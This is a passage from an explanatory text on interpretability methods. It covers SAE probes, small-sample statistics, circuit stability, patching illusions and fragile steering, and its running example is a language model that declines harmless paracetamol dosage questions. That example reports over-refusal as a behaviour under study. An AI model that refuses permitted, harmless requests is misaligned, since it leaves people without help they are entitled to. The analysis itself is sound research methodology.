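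An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not separate even the requests used for training. Probes that combined about 20 latents did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. On unfamiliar requests, a probe trained on the full reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations.

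The linear probe makes this negative result much more informative than a failed search for a latent alone. It worked on the same model and requests, so the activations clearly contained the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Without the probe, someone could have concluded that Gemma does not distinguish the two. The probe's success does not explain why the latents failed, though. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has. Alternatively, harmful intent may not be one of the model's own concepts, and the probe may combine many others.

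The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated an early version seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other differences in formatting, which probably helped the linear probes too. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched SAEs at finding such errors, and at several related tasks, with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before.

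Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, though they still expected SAEs to help with exploring puzzling behaviour. They based the decision on this experiment, on other teams' disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them, and on growing evidence of problems such as absorption and low sensitivity.

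Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. One of the researchers who ran it replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one implied a failure to find the right concepts.

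Marks's objection seems right about the team's original prediction, since a perfect dictionary would not guarantee better generalisation. It is weaker against the finding that single latents failed on the training data, which shows that no latent matched harmful intent as the datasets defined it. Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that this definition might be the problem. The model's concept of harm could match the human labels 98 percent of the time, and a latent for that concept would look like a slightly faulty detector of the human one. The commenter proposed using latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

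## How much can a small sample show?

Suppose the researchers know only five harmless dosage questions that the model declines, and the detector reports medical danger on none of them. Whether that is enough to reject the explanation depends on what the explanation claims and how often the detector misses medical danger. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that many findings in mechanistic interpretability rest on small sets of examples or qualitative judgement. This raises the worry that researchers have cherry-picked their cases or fitted their interpretations to particular inputs.

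### Claims that a single case can settle

If the claim is that a feature is active whenever the model declines a question, one declined question on which the feature is clearly inactive refutes it, however many others fit. The same exception hardly matters if the claim is that the feature is active on most declined questions. A claim that something sometimes happens needs only one clear example. One couplet would have been enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can represent a rhyme in advance, but the estimate that it does so in about half of poems depends on how many poems the researchers examined and how they chose them.

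The word "clearly" is the difficulty, because an inactive latent refutes a claim about that latent but not necessarily a claim about the feature, as happened when the "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short".

A detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 misses the feature on 20 percent of the questions where it is present. Even if the feature is present on every declined question, two checks will both come back negative 4 percent of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it takes five negative results in a row to bring the probability of such a run below 5 percent, and with a sensitivity of 0.2, it takes 14.

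The detector's sensitivity also affects the plan for the 40 declined questions, under which fewer than 30 detections would count against the explanation. Even if the feature were present on all 40, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.8 would find it on fewer than 30 about 16 percent of the time. With a sensitivity of 0.9, that would happen less than 0.2 percent of the time.

### Zero detections in *n* cases

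For a claim about a rate, we can work out how high the rate could be when the detector has found nothing. Suppose the feature is present on a share *p* of the questions that the model declines, and the detector never makes a mistake. The probability of a negative result on one question is 1 − *p*, and the probability of *n* negative results on *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability exactly 5 percent:

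(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five questions, 0.05^(1/5) is 0.55, so the upper limit on the true rate is 45 percent. If the rate were any higher, five negative results in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

If an imperfect detector has sensitivity *s* and no false positives, it detects the feature with probability *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability that the feature is present. The limit therefore applies to *p* × *s*, and we divide it by *s* to get the limit on *p*. For 10 questions and a sensitivity of 0.5, the limit on *p* is 26 percent divided by 0.5, or 52 percent.

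| Questions, all negative | Perfect detector | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 56% | 90% | no limit |
| 10 | 26% | 32% | 52% | no limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 12% | 19% | 48% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.7% | 5.9% | 15% |

"No limit" means the division gives more than 100 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.2, ten negative results are compatible with the feature being present every time.

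Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. For more than 30 cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends dividing 3 by the number of cases to estimate how high the true rate of harm could be. The paper applies this method to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

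Assuming that there are no false positives is less risky than it looks. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that vets trying to show that a country's cattle are free of a disease usually make the same assumption, because they investigate every positive result until they have confirmed or dismissed it. The assumption is also cautious when there are no positive results. If the detector had a false-positive rate of 5 percent, 0 of 10 at a sensitivity of 0.5 would give a limit of 46 percent rather than 52, because the detector must also have produced no false alarms.

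The most common way of calculating error bars fails completely here. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* and *r* is the observed rate. With no detections, *r* is 0 and so is the standard error. The error bars vanish, as if five questions had proved that the feature never occurs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 sets of test results with between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval. For 0 of 10, both have an upper end of about 28 percent. (This is slightly above the 26 percent in the table, which comes from a one-sided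 limit.)

The positive control is also a small sample. The plan required the detector to find the feature on at least 36 of 40 risky requests. If it finds exactly 36, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.77 to 0.96. A detector that only just passes could therefore have a sensitivity of 0.8, which would mean a 16 percent risk of rejecting a feature that is always there.

All these limits also assume that the cases are a fair sample of a larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If someone collected the five most absurd refusals they could find, the 45 percent limit would apply to absurd refusals and might be wrong for ordinary ones.

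### Weighing two explanations

A limit of 45 percent doesn't measure how strongly five negative results count against an explanation that predicts 90 percent, and it is a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use upper limits to be cautious can make mistakes when they use those limits in later predictions or decisions, and recommends using all the available information. In the paracetamol case, that information includes what each explanation predicts.

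Suppose the danger explanation predicts that the feature is present on 90 percent of the declined questions. The alternative, that the model reacts to a drug name next to "milligrams", predicts it on 5 percent. The detector has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If a share *p* of the questions have the feature, the probability of a detection on any one of them is

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × 0.05.

The first term covers questions that have the feature, and the second covers false alarms on the rest. Michael, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, use the same formula to work out whether a village still has a parasite. The table applies it to five questions with no detections:

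| Step | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a detection if the danger explanation is right | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185 |
| Probability of a detection if the alternative is right | 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875 | 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575 |
| Probability of a negative result if the danger explanation is right | 1 − 0.725 = 0.275 | 1 − 0.185 = 0.815 |
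| Probability of a negative result if the alternative is right | 1 − 0.0875 = 0.9125 | 1 − 0.0575 = 0.9425 |
| How much one negative result favours the alternative | 0.9125 / 0.275 = 3.32 | 0.9425 / 0.815 = 1.16 |
| How much five negative results favour it | 3.32⁵, or about 400 to 1 | 1.16⁵, or about 2 to 1 |

These ratios multiply the odds someone gave beforehand. Suppose a researcher thought the danger explanation four times as likely as the alternative. After a test with the better detector, the researcher should think it about 100 times less likely than the alternative, but with the worse detector, still about twice as likely.

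Often nobody knows the detector's sensitivity. Suppose 0.8 and 0.2 seem equally plausible. We then need to average the probability of the result under each explanation, not the ratios of 400 and 2. If the danger explanation is right, five negative results have a probability of 0.002 with the better detector and 0.36 with the worse one, which averages to 0.18. If the alternative is right, the average is 0.69. The results therefore favour the alternative by a little under 4 to 1. They are weak evidence as long as a poor detector could easily explain them.

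The same calculation changes how to interpret the earlier result, where the detector reported the feature on 6 of the 40 declined questions. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the danger explanation predicts about 29 detections and the alternative 3 or 4, so 6 counts overwhelmingly against the danger explanation. With a sensitivity of 0.2, they predict about 7 and 2, and 6 detections favour the danger explanation by about 8 to 1. A detection can therefore be useful evidence even when the detector is weak. At a sensitivity of 0.2, it takes eight negative results to offset one detection.

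The ratio compares only these two explanations. It can't distinguish the danger explanation from the possibility that the feature accompanies the refusals without causing them, because both predict the same detections.

### When the cases are not independent

Multiplying the ratio by itself five times assumes that each question provides new evidence. If the five questions are rewordings of one another, the detector may miss the feature in all five for the same reason.

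Tokens from the same text are an extreme case. A simple classifier, trained on activations from a small reasoning model's answers to 50 questions, could tell which answer a single token came from over 90 percent of the time. A different type of classifier reached 65 percent, and chance was 2 percent. The data contained more than 10,000 tokens but only 50 answers. If a probe is trained on some of these tokens to predict whether the answer is wrong, and tested on the others, it could score well by matching each token to its answer and using that answer's label, without having learned anything about wrong answers in general. To prevent this, researchers can keep all the tokens from an answer together in either the training set or the test set, or use only one token from each answer.

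Researchers can also reduce each response to one number before counting. In an analysis of 20 chains of thought, researchers tested whether two measures of how sentences influence one another agreed. Each response supplied between 1,000 and 40,000 pairs of values. Pooling the pairs would have produced a tiny p-value even if the measures had agreed in 11 responses and disagreed in 9. A fair coin gives a split at least that favourable 41 percent of the time. The researchers instead calculated a correlation for each response and reported that it was positive in 18 of the 20. A fair coin does at least that well only about once in 5,000 tries.

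Most related cases are neither copies nor fully independent. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a formula for the loss, called the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ,

where *b* is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of cases by *D* gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. In one of its examples, an aid project asks all 75 households in each village whether they still use a donated stove. With a ρ of 0.2, *D* is 15.8, so a whole village is worth fewer than five unrelated households.

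Suppose the researchers write ten versions of each of ten dosage questions, and the detector finds nothing in any of the 100. If ρ is 0.5, *D* is 5.5, and the 100 questions give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The upper limit on the feature's rate is then roughly 15 percent, compared with 3 percent for 100 independent questions. Running one question ten times is even less useful, because the detector uses the activations at the last token of the request, which are essentially the same on every run.

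The loss can be large in real data too. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the relatedness of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error of a model's score, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, handles this by resampling whole groups of related questions. But Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors adjusted for grouping were also unreliable in small samples. With only five or ten groups, it is safer to treat each group as one case.

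### Circuits that change with the sample

The choice of examples can also affect which components researchers think are involved. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this effect using EAP-IG, a refinement of attribution patching. EAP-IG estimates how much each connection in a network contributes to a behaviour, averages the estimates over many prompts and keeps the most important connections as the circuit. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit with each.

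They then compared the circuits in pairs, dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The result is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The table gives the average overlap, with the share of prompts on which the circuits' answers differed from the full model's in brackets:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
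|---|---|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its noun | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Complete a sentence with the right name | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Give a later year | — | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The average overlap was 0.56, at which two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 of them. At 0.33, they would share 10. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8, and only one of the eight combinations in the table qualifies.

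Some of this instability comes from circuits that did not work. The Llama circuits for names disagreed with the model on about two thirds of prompts. They could also be very small, and replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75. The Llama circuits for verbs were fairly stable but disagreed with the model even more often, so a stable circuit can still match the model poorly. The instability of the circuits for years is harder to explain this way. They matched the model on about four prompts in five, yet any two of them had less than half of their connections in common on average. This fits the earlier finding that many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, though Méloux and colleagues caution that instability alone doesn't prove it.

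One cause is that a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average effect. The standard error of an average over *n* independent prompts is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so five prompts would leave an error of about 22 percent of the average effect, and 100 prompts about 5 percent. With a simpler approximation than EAP-IG, the standard deviation was often larger than the average, which would leave an error of at least 45 percent after five prompts. Errors of that size can easily move a connection across the cutoff.

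The circuit also depends on the method's settings, so more prompts would not solve the whole problem. On one fixed dataset, changing how the method combined prompts and how it replaced activations produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to prevent such instability in image classifiers. It repeats the search under 1,000 random deletions, keeps only the components selected often enough, and abstains on borderline ones. Repeating the procedure with new random seeds gave an average overlap of 0.97 across 100 kinds of image. This is a milder test than drawing new data, because the seeds change the deletions and not the images. Still, it suggests that much of the variation comes from forcing a decision on borderline components.

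If a circuit explanation of the paracetamol refusals comes from a handful of questions, failing to find one of its components on new questions may mean only that the component was borderline. Researchers should check how often the component appears under resampling before they use its presence to test the explanation.

### When to collect more data

Five cases are enough when each one is very informative. In the paracetamol example, with a sensitivity of 0.8, three negative results in a row favour the alternative by 36 to 1, and two detections in a row favour the danger explanation by 69 to 1. With a sensitivity of 0.2, it takes 21 negative results in a row to reach 20 to 1.

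The researchers can therefore test one question at a time and stop once the odds are high enough, provided they choose the stopping point in advance. If the danger explanation is true and the assumed rates are right, the chance that the odds against it ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however often the researchers look. Ordinary p-values don't have this property, so someone who checks after every case and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will get far too many false positives. Michael and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for testing insects for parasites, in which sampling continues until the count crosses either a line for declaring the parasite gone or a line for declaring it present.

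They also allow a verdict of "insufficient evidence". They assumed that 5 percent of uninfected people would test positive, so about five positive results in 100 would be unsurprising even in an uninfected village. Of three Ugandan villages surveyed for river blindness, they classified one as still infected, where 12 of 88 people tested positive, and another as free of infection, where 2 of 106 did. The third, with 7 of 101, was too close to call. A presence check needs the same option, particularly when two explanations predict similar rates. If the alternative predicted the feature on 70 percent of the declined questions instead of 5 percent, distinguishing it from the danger explanation would take about 60 independent questions, even with a sensitivity of 0.8.

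A p-value only a little below 0.05 is another reason to run more prompts. When researchers repeated earlier psychology studies, they confirmed 74 percent of main effects with original p-values of 0.005 or less, but only 28 percent of those with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Real effects usually produce smaller values. If studies have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, only about a quarter of their significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05. Replication rates may be different in interpretability, where nobody has to recruit participants. But that also makes it easy to run several hundred more prompts, so there is less excuse for relying on a p-value of 0.02.

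Sometimes there are no more cases to collect, because the model declines only a few harmless questions and every new one is a rewording of those. Researchers can then improve the detector's sensitivity instead. Five independent questions that all test negative at a sensitivity of 0.8 provide as much evidence as about 40 at a sensitivity of 0.2.

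## Does a feature that is present cause the behaviour?

Suppose the "medical danger" latent has passed every check so far. It is active on 37 of the 40 declined questions and only 4 of the answered ones, it responds to the question about the head injury but not the one about the museum, and random networks contain nothing like it. A trained habit might still cause the refusals, with the latent only accompanying it. To find out, the researchers have to change the latent and see whether the refusals change too.

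### What each intervention adds

Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature to produce the behaviour. If removing the feature makes the model answer a question it had declined, the refusal depended on the feature. Steering tests whether the feature is enough to make the model decline a question it normally answers. A steering result applies only to the strength the researchers used, which may be far above any the model produces by itself.

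Patching avoids that problem by taking the strength from a real request. Let *h* be the activations on the question about caffeine in coffee, *h′* those on the paracetamol question, and *v* a unit vector in the feature's direction. The patch replaces *h* with

*h* + (*h′·v* − *h·v*)*v*,

which gives the caffeine question the same level of danger as the paracetamol question and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. If the model now won't say how much caffeine is in a cup of coffee, that one difference is enough to produce a refusal.

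None of these tests replaces the presence check. Steering along a direction can make a model decline a request even if that direction is inactive on the requests the model ordinarily declines.

### Three controls

A change in behaviour is weak evidence if any disturbance of the same size would have caused it. The first control is therefore a disturbance in a random direction, matched in size to the ablation. Suppose the activations have a length of 100 in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and the feature's strength is 20. Ablating the feature moves the activations by 20. Ablating a random direction typically moves them by only about 100/√2,304, or 2, so it will almost always appear to have little effect. A fair comparison instead adds a random vector of length 20. If the researchers try 19 of these and none produces as many answers as ablating the feature does, p is 1/20, as in the test with 19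 random networks.

Random directions can be too weak a control, because ablating them may have little effect on the model. The second control is to ablate unrelated features that are about equally active on the same questions, such as one for units of measurement or one for polite requests. If ablating the "polite request" feature also makes the model answer, its refusals may be easy to disrupt in general.

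The third control is to check the effect on other behaviour. A model that writes gibberish is no longer declining, but it isn't answering either, so the researchers should count only replies that state the number of milligrams and check that the model still does well on unrelated tasks. The explanation also predicts that removing the medical-danger feature should make the model more willing to discuss mixing alcohol with a sedative, but should not affect its refusals to write insults. If the model stops refusing to write insults too, the researchers have probably removed something closer to refusal in general.

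### How a patch can succeed through a disconnected unit

A direction can pass the first two controls and still be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden units. Given a number *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output therefore always equals *x* and comes entirely from the third unit.

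The first unit also contains *x*, but it is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would affect the output. The table shows what happens when the network runs on an input of 1 with values patched in from a run on 5.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
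| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row takes three steps:

1. The unit vector is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations have a strength of 1/√2 along it when the input is 1, and 5/√2 when the input is 5.
2. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times the unit vector. That is (2, 2, 0), which changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
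3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The same thing happens with any pair of inputs. The patch uses information from a unit that doesn't affect the output to activate one that is normally inactive. In this example, the third unit still holds the old input, and the second holds a 2, which no input can produce. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along (1, 1, 0).

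### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the earlier one that ends "John gave an apple to". The model completes them with "Mary" by using a signal about which name came first. Makelov's team patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model choose "John".

They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the directions to patch. DAS adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found contributes little to this task, and another in the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to.

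The first column of numbers shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 percent eliminates the preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

| Patch | Average fall in preference | Sentences where the model switched names |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
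| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

This MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later, though they can still carry information, like the first unit in the toy network. When the researchers removed the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the direction's effect disappeared. Replacing the whole MLP's activations did not move the model towards the wrong name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

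In the peer-reviewed version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also describe a null model. They gave a copy of the MLP random weights, trained a direction in it, and added the change that patching caused in the copy's output to the real MLP's output. The effect was even stronger than with the real weights, so a successful patch doesn't show that this MLP learned anything about the order of names. They recommend looking for directions in bottlenecks that all the information has to pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking more than the final output.

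### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation may lie partly along such directions. Several of them had developed DAS, and Geiger also co-wrote the peer-reviewed version of the paper they criticise.

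To show this, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone accepts as the real carrier. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that does not affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching 5 into 1 along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the accepted direction fails the test.

That result depends on leaving the vector at a length of about 0.45, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the drop larger, but in this example it restores the output to 5. After the same treatment, the suspect direction, (1, 1, 0), also gives 5, or 2.6 without rescaling. So the test can't single out the suspect direction in this network either way. The output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the ignored part of any other direction leaves just that one. GPT-2's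 MLP has 768 dimensions that matter, so the test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model normally completes about 91.6 percent of the sentences correctly, and patching the MLP direction switched the name in only 4.2 percent, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that measuring the percentage fall in the model's preference for the right name can exaggerate the effect of patching. If the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50 percent, but the model behaves as before.

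GPT-2 was further from a tie than that, however. It preferred the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7 percent fall leaves about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components usually contribute to a behaviour like this, and that three contributions of this size would switch the answer.

Their second experiment changed facts that a larger model recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. It is more open to criticism because it trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may have overfitted. The peer-reviewed version partly supports this, reporting that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits to a small dataset. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for the test.

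Researchers still disagree about how to describe the MLP in an ordinary run. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. The first two units could be described as doing nothing or as carrying two signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider the second description possible but unlikely, because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP between two components that exchange a signal, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained real signals that happened to cancel. They admit that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the axes makes the suspect direction look like the real carrier. Wu and colleagues would see well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure".

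The disagreement matters less than it seems for the paracetamol refusals, because on either description the first two units together contribute nothing to the output in an ordinary run. A patch that works the same way might make the model refuse, but it wouldn't explain why the model refused without the patch.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure part of the problem by comparing the effect of a trained direction with the effect of replacing all the activations at the same place, which involves no training. To a first approximation, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of replacing everything. The sum is exact in the toy network, where (1, 1, 0) contributes 4, (1, −1, 0) contributes −4 and the third unit contributes 4, for a total of 4. One direction can therefore have a larger effect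 than replacing everything only if the others push the output back.

A search for the largest effect will find such a direction if one exists. Let *w* = (0, 2, 1) be the output's weights and Δ = (4, 0, 4) the change in the hidden units. The largest effect of any single direction is

½(*w*·Δ + |*w*||Δ|) = ½(4 + 12.65) ≈ 8.3,

about twice the effect of replacing all three units. The output would be 9.3, although the new input was only 5.

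Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen language models. They first trained directions with DAS's usual objective, which rewards a larger effect. Just before the output, these directions had a larger effect than the whole state on almost all tasks. When the researchers instead trained the directions to match what the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. In one film review, replacing the activations at the word "cherished" in a middle layer had about 10 percent of the effect of replacing the whole review, while the trained direction had 86 percent. Most of the trained direction's effect disappeared when the researchers held the model's attention fixed, so the direction had worked mainly by changing where the model attended.

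This comparison measures how far a direction's effect exceeds that of the whole state, but it does not settle the dispute, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge. The suspect direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would not stand out. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than the whole state, 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent.

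### When removing the cause changes nothing

Ablation can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a feature that causes the behaviour appear to play no role. In an invented example, the model declines when a score exceeds 2, and the danger feature contributes 3. A later component normally contributes nothing, but contributes 2.5 whenever the feature's contribution is missing. Ablating the feature therefore lowers the score only from 3 to 2.5, and the model still declines.

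Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in language models, where some components are inactive until researchers ablate another component, and then perform part of its function. Researchers can detect such a backup by repeating the ablation while holding later components at their values from the ordinary run. In the example, the backup then stays at 0, the score falls to 0 and the model answers. Researchers can also ablate the feature and the suspected backup together, and compare the result with equally large ablations elsewhere as a control, because removing enough of a model will stop any behaviour.

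If there is a backup mechanism, the feature did produce the refusal, but the model would have refused without it. Suppressing the feature therefore won't stop the refusals, even though the feature is part of the correct explanation of how they arise.

### A latent for "cryptographic keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how convincing a wrong explanation can look before anyone runs these tests. The study gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences of the kind that Makelov and colleagues used. The model completed 239 correctly, and the study looked for SAE latents that were more active on the 61 it failed. Of 24,576 latents, 146 differed significantly between the two groups after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

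Latent 17,491 best separated the failures from the successes, with a Cohen's *d* of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. Its automatic label described cryptographic keys, and "the keys" is one of the eight objects that people hand over in the sentences. This suggested a mechanism in which the word activates a concept from computer security, which then disrupts the model's handling of the names.

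The sentences about keys were certainly hard for the model. It failed on 42 of those 45, but on only 19 of the other 255. The latent was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, which are the same numbers, so it was evidently detecting the word whether or not the model failed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran three controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablate the latent in the 45 sentences about keys | Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from 3 correct answers to 2 |
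| Predict failure from the raw activations, without the SAE | A plain probe ranked a failure above a success 92.9% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the best 100 latents |
| Generate the sentences again with other random seeds | Across five seeds the model failed on 75–93% of sentences about keys, but four different latents came top |

If the latent caused the failures, ablating it should have raised accuracy towards the 92.5 percent that the model achieved on the other sentences. It didn't, which removed the main support for the mechanism. The probe showed that the SAE had supplied a suggestive name but didn't help predict failure. Across the five seeds, the effect of the word was stable but the choice of latent wasn't. Without these controls, a fact about one word in the test could have been published as a claim about interference between concepts.

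The controls don't rule out a role for the latent. The ten best latents had values of *d* between 2.66 and 2.93, so a slightly different set of sentences could easily reorder them. Several probably respond to "keys", and if so, ablating one would leave the others in place. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also mention that the damage may happen in an earlier layer. Patching all the activations from a sentence about a book into the same sentence about keys, one layer at a time, would test both possibilities.

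The model may also be continuing a stock phrase, such as "the keys to the car", which counts as a failure because the scoring accepts only the right name. Results in the peer-reviewed paper by Makelov and colleagues are consistent with this. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in about 99 percent of their sentences but completed only about 91 percent correctly, so in most failures some other word must have ranked first.

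### Averages and fragile steering

The ablation in the audit reduced the number of correct answers by one. That could mean that the result changed on one sentence, or that the model lost all three of its correct answers and gained two others. Steering results have the same problem. Suppose that adding the danger direction raises the log-odds of a refusal by 2 on 30 questions and lowers them by 2 on another 10. The average is a rise of 1, the same as if the log-odds had risen by 1 on every question. But the danger explanation predicts no falls, so the 10 falls are evidence against it, or at least against the claim that the direction means the same thing on every question.

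An average can mislead even when it does not combine opposite effects. One direction tested by Makelov and colleagues reduced the model's preference by 111.5 percent on average but switched the name in only 45.1 percent of sentences, although they write that an average above 100 percent means the patch reverses the preference more often than not. Because the score is a ratio, a few sentences on which the model was nearly undecided can greatly raise the average. Researchers should therefore plot the effect on each example, or at least report how many examples moved each way.

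Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used the open model Llama 3.1 8B and publicly available SAEs to try to reproduce the main results that Templeton and colleagues had reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. They extracted features and steered with them, but the steering was sensitive to the layer, strength and context, and they had difficulty telling features on similar themes apart. This casts doubt on how far the original results generalise, but it doesn't show that the original demonstrations were wrong, since Ronge and colleagues had to use a different model.

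The fragility matters because researchers use steering to confirm what a latent represents, and companies use it in safety audits. As with the choice of detector, someone who tries enough layers, strengths and prompts will probably find a convincing example. Researchers should therefore choose the settings on the exploratory half of the data, and the final test should use the random directions and unrelated features at the same layer and strength.

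Ronge and colleagues conclude that the field should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling output. However, steering that works only at certain layers and strengths is a problem for control as well as for interpretation.

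## What happened when three explanations of the same small network were compared?

In 2023 and 2024, three teams studied the same kind of small neural network and explained it differently. Each team found structure that its explanation predicted, and the first two also ran ablations that seemed to confirm their accounts. The networks were small enough to test on every possible input, and mathematicians understand the task completely, so this case shows what presence checks and interventions can establish under nearly ideal conditions.

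### The symmetries of a triangle

The networks learned to combine the elements of a group. The six moves that land an equilateral triangle exactly on its own outline are a small example: leaving it alone, rotating it by a third of a turn in either direction, and three reflections, each of which keeps one corner in place and swaps the other two. Making one move and then another always has the same effect as one of the six, and every move can be undone. A **group** is a collection with these properties.

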